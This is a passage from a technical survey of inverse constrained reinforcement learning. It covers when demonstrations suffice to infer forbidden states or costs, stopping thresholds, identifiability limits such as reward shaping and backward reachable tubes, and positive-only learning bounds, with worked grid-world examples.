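Adding the real constraint raises the probability of the recording from 5 per cent to 50. Adding the false one raises it to 100, but only because the expert had to take one of two equally good routes and a single recording can show only one of them. If the bottom row is open, a recording of the expert taking that route will rule out the false constraint.

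### When to stop adding constraints

The usual preference for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data conflicts with maximum likelihood, which usually selects a large set. A learner therefore needs a rule for how much better a larger set must explain the data to be chosen over a smaller one.

In Scobee and Sastry's method, the stopping threshold $d$ plays this role. They measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted distribution of trajectories is from the recorded one, and stop when the next candidate would reduce it by no more than $d$. Because only $Z$ changes, the reduction is exactly

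$$\ln Z(C) - \ln Z(C \cup \{c\}) = -\ln(1-q).$$

At the paper's preferred threshold of $d = 0.1$, the learner adds a candidate only if it blocks more than 9.5 per cent of the remaining probability. This is equivalent to greedily maximizing the average log-likelihood per demonstration, minus a penalty of $d$ for each constraint added.

The threshold excludes many false constraints, but it can also permanently exclude true ones, because the average gain from a candidate does not grow with the number of demonstrations. If a true constraint blocks 5 per cent of the remaining probability, its gain is 0.05, and a learner with a threshold of 0.1 will exclude it whether it has seen ten demonstrations or a million.

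The stopping rule can also miss constraints when several hold at once. Suppose ten true constraints each block a different 9 per cent of the nominal probability. Together they confine the expert to the remaining tenth, but each one alone reduces the divergence by only 0.094, so at a threshold of 0.1 the learner stops before adding any of them. Searching over whole sets would avoid this, but *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and other later methods don't search combinations directly either. According to Liu and colleagues, they typically penalise the overall scale of the constraint instead. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the search for a minimal set as intractable and greedy solutions as the practical option.

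There are alternatives to preferring few constraints. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single set. *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations* (2024) takes the opposite approach and starts with many constraints. A robot learns the order in which to do things with its two hands. If one action has always come before another, the robot assumes that it must, and relaxes the rule when a demonstration contradicts it. In 100 simulated learning scenarios, this approach found every true constraint regardless of the number of demonstrations. This is to be expected if the expert never breaks a rule, because more data can then only remove false constraints.

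### How many demonstrations remove the harmless candidates?

Suppose the true constraints leave the expert with four equally good trajectories, and the learner also has some harmless candidates in mind, meaning rules that do not actually hold. Each would forbid one of the four trajectories. A demonstration contradicts a given harmless candidate one time in four, so the candidate survives $N$ demonstrations with probability $(3/4)^N$. By the union bound, the probability that any of $k$ harmless candidates survives is at most

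$$k\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^N.$$

For 100 candidates this falls below 5 per cent after 27 demonstrations, and for 10,000 after 43, while the number of possible sets grows from $2^{100}$ to $2^{10{,}000}$. Applying the same bound to every set separately would require 252 demonstrations in the first case and about 24,000 in the second.

This example needs even fewer than 27 demonstrations. All the candidates concern the same four trajectories, so they are all ruled out once the expert has taken each trajectory at least once. Sixteen demonstrations make that at least 95 per cent likely, however many candidates there are.

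The figures of 27 and 43 are accurate when the candidates are independent of one another. Imagine a route through 100 rooms, each with four equally good doors, where the learner suspects one door in each room. If the expert chooses a door at random in every room, the learner needs 27 demonstrations, and 26 are not quite enough. With 10,000 rooms, the learner needs 43. The number of demonstrations needed therefore does grow with the logarithm of $k$ in this case, but the increase is small.

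Candidates that forbid only rarely used trajectories take many more demonstrations to rule out. If each harmless candidate forbids only something the expert does 1 per cent of the time, the survival probability is $0.99^N$ and the bound for 100 candidates is 757 demonstrations. Having a hundred times as many candidates raises this to 1,215. By comparison, making the forbidden behaviour 25 times rarer, from a quarter of demonstrations to one in a hundred, raises the bound for 100 candidates from 27 to 757.

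The learner also has to be sure that the expert never breaks the rules, because Scobee and Sastry's method drops a constraint after a single violation. If the expert breaks a true rule in 1 per cent of demonstrations, that rule is contradicted as often as the rare harmless candidates are. After 757 demonstrations, the chance that the rule is still a candidate is about one in two thousand, and more data would lower it further.

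The stopping threshold offers another way to deal with rare behaviour, which is to ignore it. Once the learner has added all the true constraints, its model matches the expert's behaviour, and the share $q$ that a harmless candidate blocks is also the probability that the next demonstration contradicts it. A harmless candidate large enough to pass the threshold then survives $N$ demonstrations with probability below $e^{-dN}$. The learner can therefore keep the risk of adding any of them below 5 per cent with these numbers of demonstrations:

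| Threshold $d$ | Share a candidate must block | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 16 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 77 | 123 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 153 | 245 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 761 | 1,221 |

The threshold replaces the separation in the elimination bound. It would make sense to lower the threshold as data accumulate, to about $\ln(k/\delta)/N$ for an accepted failure probability $\delta$. With 100 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.0076, low enough to detect constraints that block less than 1 per cent of the probability.

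The calculation doesn't cover mistakes made earlier in the search. While some true constraints are still missing, the model may predict that the expert will use a permitted corridor that leads only to a forbidden cell. The corridor then looks like a strong candidate constraint, and the expert has no reason to walk down it and show that it is permitted.

### The early grid-world experiments

On Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid, the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and prefers short routes. The true constraints included forbidden cells, a forbidden move and a forbidden colour. With 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected only true constraints, beginning with the colour. It missed at least one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it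 were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was to be expected.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent sets of recordings at each setting. Their false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that are not real, fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the recordings extremely well, but many of its constraints were false.

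These trends agree with the calculation above. For 92 candidates and a threshold of 0.1, the calculation gives 76 as the number of demonstrations needed, so 100 should be plenty and ten offer almost no protection. But the trends come from a single grid, with a simulated expert that behaves exactly as the method assumes.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, and divided the floor into cells one foot wide. At the same threshold, the algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three cells that were free. People were already unlikely to reach the obstacle cells it missed, given the cells it had found. Lowering the threshold would have added some of the missed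 cells, probably along with more false ones.

When actions have random outcomes, an expert can enter a forbidden cell by accident. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to this case by defining a constraint on a cell as a ban on any action whose chance of leading there exceeds a set limit. Landing there by accident does not contradict the constraint unless the action exceeded that limit. In their grid world, the agent's move goes in a random wrong direction one time in ten and the limit is 25 per cent, so the agent may pass beside a forbidden cell but may not aim for it.

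With 100 synthetic demonstrations, the first three constraints the algorithm added sharply increased the likelihood. The gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was still correct, but the sixth was wrong. It lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints further out remained unidentified. The drop in gains was therefore not a reliable sign that the true constraints had run out, since stopping there would have missed the fifth. More demonstrations of the same kind might well remove the false constraint, but they would provide little information about the cells beyond the edge unless the learner could also query combinations of candidates.

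### Later results

Glazier and colleagues compared their method directly with Scobee and Sastry's on the same grid and with the same false positive measure, using ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. Their method learns a penalty for each of the 92 features at once, instead of adding constraints one at a time, then converts the penalties into probabilities that a constraint exists. Treating every probability of at least 0.6 as a hard constraint worked as well as the older method or better. A cut-off above 0.7 reduced false positives further but made the predicted behaviour less accurate, because the learner left out constraints that mattered.

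That last result shows the weakness of counting only false positives, since a learner that selects nothing has none. Glazier and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that counting missed constraints can also be misleading. If no sensible route goes near a forbidden cell in the corner, no method could be expected to find it. Their argument is fair for comparing methods, but a user who later sends a robot to that corner still needs to know about the cell.

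*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) keeps the greedy search and its threshold but drops the assumption that the learner knows the reward. The experts share the same constraints but have different preferences, with some preferring to walk on grass and others on rocks. The algorithm sorts unlabelled recordings into groups, learns a reward for each group, and adds a constraint if it raises the likelihood of all the recordings taken together.

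Experiments on a five-by-five grid used thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. False positives were most common with a single demonstration, then fell and levelled off as more were added. The threshold of 2 consistently produced the fewest, as expected, since it excludes any candidate that blocks less than 86 per cent of the remaining probability.

Their false positive rate is the share of permitted cells that the learner wrongly forbids, so it looks much lower than Scobee and Sastry's, which is the share of selected constraints that are not real. Over 50 runs at a threshold of 0.05, the rate was 2 per cent by their measure and about 13 per cent by Scobee and Sastry's, since only 87 per cent of the constraints the learner selected were real. The learner found 95.5 per cent of the true constraints.

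Shah and colleagues also enlarged the grid from 25 cells to 100 while keeping 20 demonstrations, and the false positive rate rose only slightly. The learner still made many more mistakes, because with four times as many permitted cells, even a constant rate would mean four times as many wrongly forbidden cells. The small rise in the rate is therefore not good evidence that extra candidates make little difference. The demonstrations covered a smaller part of the larger grid, and many of the new candidates were cells the experts rarely visited.

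In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot must infer its partner's constraints from earlier recordings of the partner working with someone else. The paper measures error as the normalised Hamming distance between the inferred and true constraint sets, which counts both missed and false constraints. With two robot arms on mobile bases, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, whereas error inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations would have fallen only to about 0.024. The other participant's behaviour also provided information. In a version with fixed arms, using both participants' behaviour roughly halved the error compared with watching the constrained partner alone.

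## Which constraints can no number of demonstrations tell apart?

If the expert would behave the same way under a wrong candidate as under the true constraint on every task, the separation is zero and the elimination bound is infinite. A learner cannot distinguish the two candidates from demonstrations, so if it must choose between them, it has to guess or use a preference, such as the one for small constraints.

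Whether any constraints are impossible to tell apart depends on the candidate class. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a large grid where a solid block of ten by ten cells is off limits. The robot can't reach the 64 inner cells without crossing the block's outer ring, so no task can show whether the inner cells are permitted. If every set of cells is a candidate, at least $2^{64}$ candidates, about 18 quintillion, will fit any number of demonstrations. If only solid rectangles are candidates, the full block is the only one of these in the class, and four trips, one around each side of the block, are enough to identify it.

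### Places the expert never goes

Chou and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, demonstrations can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. If motion is continuous, they can prove only the edge itself forbidden. The reward can also make part of this outer shell impossible to identify, which is why their five-by-five grid ended with three candidates that no task could tell apart.

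Momentum can also make two constraints indistinguishable. A car travelling fast towards a tree can reach a point where it can no longer stop or turn in time. In control theory, the states in which the car has already hit the tree are the failure set, and the states from which it cannot avoid doing so are the backward reachable tube. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that forbidding the tube and forbidding only the failure set lead to the same best policies. An expert who entered the tube would later hit the tree, so an expert who avoids the tree must also avoid the tube. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, because the tube includes the failure set.

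The same argument applies to every set between the failure set and the tube. If $k$ cells are in the tube but not in the failure set, the $2^k$ constraints that forbid the failure set and any subset of those cells all fit the demonstrations equally well. New destinations or rewards don't help, because the argument holds for any reward as long as the car handles the same way.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car-like robot and a circular obstacle, using demonstrations from about 200 start-goal pairs. They ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on an agile and a sluggish version of the robot. The agile robot could turn away almost at once, so its tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, and the learned constraint looked like the obstacle. For the sluggish robot, the learned region was larger and resembled the tube that a standard solver had computed. The match was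 only approximate, which they attribute to areas the experts seldom visited. They also suggest that such methods seemed to recover the true constraint in earlier experiments because those experiments commonly used agile systems.

### Different costs, same ranking

Ties also arise when candidates are numerical costs instead of forbidden sets. In the simplest case, doubling every cost and the limit only changes the units, so the same policies satisfy the constraint.

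Cost shaping is less obvious. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called a potential, and replace the cost $c$ with

$$c'(s,a) = c(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When we add up the discounted costs along a trajectory, each potential that one step subtracts is added back at the next, and only the first remains. The total cost of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, the expected potential at the start. If we move the limit by that amount, the permitted policies are the same as before. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the corresponding result for rewards in 1999, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes later versions in which the potential also depends on the action or on time.

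Suppose, for example, that each step spent in E on the nine-cell grid costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\Phi$ is -1 at E and zero elsewhere, the reshaped version charges 0.9 for each move into E and nothing for the step spent there. The move comes one step earlier, so its cost is discounted by one less factor of $\gamma$, and the two versions give equal discounted totals for any trip that starts outside E. No demonstration of such a trip can show which version the expert obeys. A class in which costs depend only on the cell contains the first version but not the second.

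Each state has one potential, so if every state and action can have a separate cost, there is always a family of cost functions that no number of demonstrations can tell apart. This family has as many free parameters as there are states. When the constraint is soft, the formula that Yue and colleagues derive for the feasible cost set includes a shaping term of this kind.

### Do enough different experts fix the cost?

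Kim and colleagues state a condition under which demonstrations should determine the cost except for its scale. They describe each expert by an occupancy measure $\rho$, which gives the fraction of time the expert's policy spends in each state-action pair. The expected cost is the inner product $\langle \rho, c\rangle$. In their convention, costs can be negative and the limit is zero, so each expert whom the constraint prevents from earning more reward gives one linear equation, $\langle \rho, c^*\rangle = 0$, for the true cost $c^*$.

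Their Lemma 3.2 takes $|S||A|$ distinct optimal experts, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Each expert must lie in the relative interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, and none may be a mixture of the others. The lemma then states that $c^*$ is, up to scale, the only nonzero vector in

$$\mathrm{Nul}\begin{pmatrix} \rho_1-\rho_2\\ \vdots\\ \rho_{|S||A|-1}-\rho_{|S||A|}\end{pmatrix},$$

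the set of vectors orthogonal to every one of these differences.

The lemma cannot be right as printed. The shares in an occupancy measure add up to one, so the entries of any difference add up to zero. The constant vector, with 1 in every entry, is therefore orthogonal to all the differences, as is $c^*$. Unless $c^*$ is itself constant, in which case every policy has the same cost, the null space has at least two dimensions whichever experts we choose. The paper gives only an informal argument for the lemma, though its appendix contains proofs of its other results.

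Amin, Jiang and Singh had already dealt with this problem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which Kim and colleagues cite. They study experts who maximise the sum of a known task reward and an unknown reward that all tasks share. They note that the constant direction can never be recovered, for the same reason, and remove it by fixing one state's reward at zero.

The error is easiest to see with one state and two actions, where the expert may take the second action at most three-quarters of the time. With a cost limit of zero, this constraint can be expressed by costs of $-3$ for the first action and 1 for the second, or any positive multiple of these. Only one occupancy measure, $(1/4, 3/4)$, meets the limit exactly. Kim and colleagues say that this case needs two expert policies, but there is no second occupancy measure to subtract from the first.

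The single measure is enough if we use it directly, because the equation $\tfrac14 c_1 + \tfrac34 c_2 = 0$ gives $c_1 = -3c_2$, which is the true cost up to scale. This suggests fixing the problem by putting the measures themselves in the rows instead of their differences. The constant vector is then no longer a solution, because its inner product with each measure is 1, not 0. The learner needs $|S||A|-1$ linearly independent measures, one fewer than the lemma requires. Linear independence is a stronger requirement than the lemma's ban on mixtures, because any number of points on a circle satisfy the ban but all lie in one plane.

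In the discounted case, even the repaired version leaves shaping undetermined if every task starts from the same distribution $\nu_0$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the flow conditions that every occupancy measure has to satisfy. The share of time spent in a state must match the share arriving there:

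$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

There is one such equation per state, so at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ measures that meet the cost limit can be linearly independent. With nine cells and four moves, the cost has 36 entries but at most 27 measures are independent, so at least nine dimensions stay free. These are the true cost and eight kinds of shaping whose average potential at the start is zero. The printed version leaves at least ten dimensions free.

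Varying the starting points can remove the other eight. Shaping changes the total cost by the potential of the starting cell, so if the same zero limit applies from every cell, the potential must be zero in every cell. There may then be 35 independent measures, which would determine the cost up to scale.

The relative-interior condition creates another problem. On the grid, an expert in the relative interior takes every available action some of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's characterisation of optimal policies implies that an expert who purely maximises reward can do this only if the reward is, apart from shaping, a multiple of the cost. If the reward favoured some permitted policies over others with the same cost, the expert would move towards them until it stopped taking some action. All the lemma's experts would therefore perform essentially the same task, and the learner could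 infer the cost from the reward, which it already knows. The condition also excludes hard constraints with non-negative costs, because experts under those constraints never take a forbidden action.

### Why a second task helps

More demonstrations of one task help estimate its occupancy measure more precisely, but they don't add an equation. A different reward can lead the expert to another part of the boundary or make a different shortcut worth taking.

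A grid has two rows, with cells 1 to 4 along the top and 5 to 8 directly below them. Only cell 2 is forbidden, but the learner starts with all 256 possible sets of forbidden cells as candidates. The expert starts in cell 1 and gets a reward for reaching cell 4. The top row would take three steps, but the expert goes down, along the bottom and up again, which takes five. This leaves three candidates: cell 2 is forbidden, cell 3 is, or both are. If the expert always takes this route, more demonstrations will not rule out any of the three.

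If the reward is moved to cell 3, the expert goes from cell 1 through cells 5, 6 and 7 to cell 3, which takes four steps, while the direct route through cell 2 takes two. The expert enters cell 3, so that cell is permitted, and only a ban on cell 2 can explain the detour. One demonstration with this reward therefore shows that cell 2 is forbidden, which even a million demonstrations with the first reward could not show.

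If the expert chose at random among equally short routes, it would eventually reach cell 4 through cell 3, and the first task would have been enough. But one task usually leaves much of the environment unvisited, and in the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, the constraints inferred from a single task included walls that didn't exist.

Changing the reward also has limits. Amin and colleagues analyse a fixed environment in which the learner can choose any task reward. If all policies have the same value in some direction, no sequence of rewards reveals anything about that direction. Otherwise, the error bound they can guarantee is inversely proportional to a measure of how widely the policies' occupancy measures spread in the least varied direction. For example, a hundred errands that all use the same corridor may reveal little more than one errand does.

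### Known constraints, unknown rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Their main example again has one state and two actions, and the expert may choose the second action at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert is noisy in the same way as Scobee and Sastry's. The second action's reward is higher by 2, so the expert would choose it 88 per cent of the time without the constraint, but the constraint reduces this to 75 per cent.

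Without any constraint, an expert whose reward difference was only 1.1 would choose the second action 75 per cent of the time. With the constraint, every difference of 1.1 or more produces the same behaviour, so a learner with unlimited data can learn only that the difference is at least 1.1. In an unconstrained problem, this type of expert's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping. The paper proves that each constraint that holds the expert at its limit can add another direction in which the reward can vary without changing the expert's behaviour.

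Their result can also be used to find the cost. Suppose the learner knows the reward and exactly how random the expert is, and observes the full policy under one soft constraint at its limit. Subtracting the reward that the policy appears to maximise from the true reward leaves a positive multiple of the cost, plus shaping, so one task is enough to find the cost up to scale and shaping. This kind of expert's policy reveals much more than a perfect maximiser's, but only if the learner's model of the randomness is right.

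Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for experts with enough randomness, the inferred reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment never achieve this if every reward table is a candidate and there is more than one state. They may achieve it with a restricted class if none of its members differ only by shaping or by a multiple of a constraint's cost.

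One experiment compared two classes on a 36-cell grid with two constrained regions. One class had 20 parameters, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, and the other had 36, one for every cell. The learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so more demonstrations could not have improved the results. Under the original constraints, both classes led to almost optimal policies. When the constraints were lifted, the smaller class still did, but the larger one fell 0.0017 short of the best possible value. This loss is small and was measured on a single grid, but it comes entirely from ties. Ignoring the constraints during learning led to much larger losses, 0.29 for the smaller class and 0.59 for the larger.

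If the reward and the constraints are both unknown, more combinations of the two fit the demonstrations equally well. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) concludes that choosing one would require a stated preference among them.

### Is exact recovery worth pursuing?

Kim and colleagues call identifying the true constraint "too strong a goal", because it requires knowing the constraint's value everywhere, including places where no learner would have a reason to go. Their guarantee for new tasks from the same distribution does not require identifying the true constraint, but it assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

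Amin and colleagues offer some support for this from their related problem. Their learner attempts a series of tasks, which an adversary may choose, and sees a demonstration only when its policy falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. With $d$ unknown values, it makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. For the nine-cell grid with one cell's reward fixed, $d = 8$, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives at most 680. The learner may never identify the shared reward, since the adversary can keep setting tasks that reveal nothing new about it.

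They also prove that if no possible task could make the learner err again, its estimate of every value must be within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Acting well on every possible task therefore requires identification, but acting well on familiar tasks does not, so the disagreement is largely about which tasks the learner will face.

Changed dynamics show most clearly why it matters which of these constraints a learner infers. Suppose the floor of the nine-cell grid becomes slippery, so that the robot sometimes slides into E while heading somewhere else. A cost for being in E counts those slides. The shaped version counts only choices to move into E, so it leaves them out, although the two costs were equivalent on the old floor. Similarly, a robot that can jump two cells could land inside the ten-by-ten block, and a learner that had guessed the inner cells were permitted would allow this.

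Qadri and colleagues describe a milder failure. A constraint learned from a sluggish car forbids states from which an agile car could still escape, so the agile car is needlessly cautious and may be unable to do some tasks. Transferring a constraint from an agile car to a sluggish one causes no such loss if the agile car was agile enough that its tube was just the obstacle.

There is a strong case for settling for safe behaviour when a robot stays in the environment where the experts worked. But if it will have a different body or work under different limits, the remaining ties between constraints can matter a great deal, and more demonstrations of the old kind will not remove them. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every resulting constraint forbids, though they have not tested this. *Inferring Transferable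 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for rewards, with the learner selecting the dynamics under which it observes the expert to reduce the worst-case loss after transfer. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that the true rewards satisfy a fixed normalisation, which makes the answer unique. If the assumption is false, the learner still gets a single answer, and the demonstrations from the original environment won't show that it is wrong.

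## What must be small when the learner sees only permitted behaviour?

If a learner doesn't know the reward, or uses a method that ignores it, it can't use the shortcuts that the expert didn't take as evidence. The demonstrations then give it only a list of points that the constraint permits. A point can be a cell, a state-action pair or a set of sensor readings. The list can show that a candidate is too strict, but never that one is too loose.

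Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that a candidate permitting everything fits every possible list of permitted points. Choosing any candidate that fits the data is therefore no longer good enough, and the learner needs a more cautious rule.

### The closure of a sample

The cautious rule is to do only what every surviving candidate permits. If we write each candidate $h$ as the set of points it permits, these are the points in

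$$\mathrm{Clos}(S) = \bigcap_{h \in \mathcal{H},\; S \subseteq h} h ,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the candidate class and $S$ is the list of observed points. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use this set, the closure of the sample, throughout *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*.

Acting inside the closure is always safe if the true constraint is in the class. The demonstrations never contradict the true constraint, so it is one of the sets whose intersection is the closure, and the closure cannot contain anything it forbids. This holds for any number of demonstrations. The closure is also the largest set with this guarantee, because for any point outside it, some surviving candidate forbids that point and may be the true constraint.

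The learner can err only by being too cautious. As demonstrations eliminate candidates, the closure grows, and the sample complexity is the number of points needed for the closure to cover, say, 90 per cent of what the expert will do next. If every set of cells is a candidate, the closure contains only the cells the expert has visited, which is the overly conservative outcome Kim and colleagues describe.

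The guarantee also depends on the expert never violating the constraint. If the expert visits a forbidden point even once, the learner discards the true constraint, and the closure may then contain other forbidden points.

### One forbidden cell in a hundred

Suppose exactly one cell of a ten-by-ten grid is off limits. There are 100 candidates, so identifying the right one takes less than 7 bits. The learner sees a series of independent visits, each to a cell drawn uniformly at random from the 99 safe ones.

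A visit eliminates only the candidate that forbids the visited cell, and a repeat visit eliminates nothing. The first visit therefore provides about 0.015 bits. The learner can be sure of the answer only when the expert has been to all 99 safe cells. While $j$ of them are still unvisited, the next new one takes $99/j$ visits on average, so the expected total is

$$99\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{99}\right) \approx 513 .$$

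With a separation of $1/99$, the elimination bound gives 753 visits for 95 per cent confidence. Increasing the number of cells from 100 to 1,000 raises the average number of visits nearly fifteenfold, to about 7,477.

Acting safely takes fewer visits than identifying the forbidden cell, but not dramatically fewer. The closure is the set of visited cells, and after 227 visits it misses 10 per cent of the expert's future visits on average. Those figures would be the same if any combination of cells could be forbidden, so reaching this level takes as many visits with 100 candidates as with $2^{100}$.

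Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They study programs that learn to check a language model's reasoning. In one of their settings, the program sees only correct chains. It must never accept a faulty chain but must accept a good share of the correct ones. In their worst case, each candidate rejects one block of chains and accepts the rest, as each candidate on the grid forbids one cell.

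In their argument, applied to the grid, at least 75 cells are unvisited after 25 visits, and the forbidden cell is equally likely to be any of them. A learner that permits at least half the safe cells must permit 50, of which at least 25 are unvisited, so it permits the forbidden cell with probability at least one third. The same argument works for any number of candidates $N$, so the number of examples has to grow in proportion to $N$. Balcan and colleagues' method needs only about $\log N$ examples when it receives faulty examples as well as correct ones.

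Their upper bound explains where the logarithm went. The learner ends up with the intersection of whichever candidates survive, and a list of $N$ candidates has $2^N$ possible groups of survivors. The probability that $m$ independent examples leave a group whose intersection misses more than a share $\epsilon$ of permitted behaviour is at most $2^N e^{-\epsilon m}$. For a failure probability of $\delta$, it is therefore enough to have

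$$m \ge \frac{N\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} .$$

For 100 candidates, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 724 examples. The bound is still logarithmic, but in the number of sets the learner might end up with rather than the number of candidates. If the class already contains every intersection of its candidates, there are at most $N$ such sets and the bound again grows with $\log N$. In one of the paper's examples, there are $n$ possible axioms and each of the $2^n$ candidates accepts a different selection of them. This class contains every intersection of its candidates, so the learner needs a number of examples proportional to $n$ instead of $2^n$.

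A known reward can greatly reduce the data needed in the 100-cell problem. Suppose the expert wants to get from the cell on the left of the forbidden one to the cell on its right, moving up, down, left or right. The direct route takes two steps, but the expert takes four. Only the cell in between could explain the detour, so by the reasoning of Chou and colleagues, a single demonstration identifies the forbidden cell, which would otherwise take 513 visits.

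However, the tasks have to produce such a detour. If the start and goal are random, a forbidden cell near the middle of the grid forces a detour on only about one trip in 120, because most trips have an equally short route around it. A forbidden cell in the corner never forces a detour. The learner would then still have to rely on visited cells, though each trip would supply several.

### Boxes and half-planes

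If the class is infinite, we cannot count its intersections, but we can measure the VC dimension of its intersection closure, the class with all those intersections added. According to the classical result, which Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) trace in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* to Natarajan in 1987, Shvaytser in 1990 and Kivinen in 1995, learning from permitted points alone works exactly when the intersection closure has finite VC dimension. Writing that dimension as $d_\cap$, the number of points needed is of order

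$$\frac{d_\cap + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

$d_\cap$ is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ points such that one candidate permits all of them and, for each point, some candidate forbids that point and permits the other $k-1$. Intersecting these candidates in different combinations produces every possible labelling of the $k$ points. Conversely, if an intersection permits all the points but one, at least one of the intersected candidates must forbid that point and permit the rest. On the grid with one forbidden cell, $d_\cap$ is 99.

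Upright boxes pass this test. Suppose a machine may operate only within some range of temperatures and some range of speeds. The permitted region is a rectangle, the overlap of two rectangles is another rectangle, and the closure of a sample is the smallest rectangle that contains it. To bound the error, draw a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, wide enough to hold a share $\epsilon/4$ of the expert's behaviour. If the sample has a point in all four strips, the closure misses at most $\epsilon$. The chance that some strip is empty after $m$ points is at most $4e^{-\epsilon m/4}$, which gives

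$$m \ge \frac{4}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta},$$

or 176 points for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides, so $2n$ replaces each 4. With 20 measurements the figure is 2,674, although the number of possible boxes is infinite in both cases.

Half-planes are at least as simple as rectangles by the usual measures. The permitted region is everything on one side of a line, and the VC dimension is 3, compared with 4 for rectangles. But the closure of a sample, which is the intersection of all half-planes that contain it, is its convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the expert's points all lie on a circle, the hull of a million of them contains no other point of the circle, because a line can cut off any new point while leaving the million on the permitted side. The next point is practically certain to fall outside the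 closure, so no number of points is enough.

This is a worst case. If the expert's points were spread evenly over the whole disc, the hull of 1,000 of them would miss only about 3 per cent of it. But the classical theorem requires one sample size that works for every distribution of points, and half-planes don't have one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that half-planes become learnable if the learner can also ask whether particular points are permitted.

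Scoring rules, a natural way to write down a constraint, have a similar problem. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, and a candidate permits a situation if its weighted score is high enough. The VC dimension of this class is 11, but $d_\cap$ is 1,024, because for each of the 1,024 combinations of features, some choice of weights rejects only that combination. A learner that sees only permitted situations therefore cannot conclude from seeing one combination permitted that another is safe.

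A class can have a very small VC dimension and still be unlearnable from permitted examples. Take an infinite set of points and assume that at most one is forbidden. No candidate forbids two points, so the VC dimension is 1, the lowest value for a nontrivial class. Yet after seeing any finite list of permitted points, the learner still can't tell whether any other point is forbidden. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this class is not learnable even when the learner can ask questions.

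For constraint inference, it matters a great deal whether the simple shape is the permitted region or the forbidden one. These are the figures for a corridor of 100 cells:

| What is off limits | Candidates | VC dimension | VC dimension of intersection closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of cells | $2^{100}$ | 100 | 100 |
| One unbroken stretch, or nothing | 5,051 | 2 | 100 |
| Exactly one cell | 100 | 1 | 99 |
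| Everything outside one unbroken stretch | 5,050 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything from some cell onward, or nothing | 101 | 1 | 1 |

An operating range is easy to learn from safe behaviour, but an obstacle is not. If the permitted region is a single stretch and the expert has used cells 10 and 90, every cell between them is safe. If the forbidden region is a single stretch instead, it could be any cell the expert has not used. If the corridor were divided into 1,000 cells, the second row of the table would rise to 1,000, while the last two rows would stay at 2 and 1.

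### When the answer has to be a candidate

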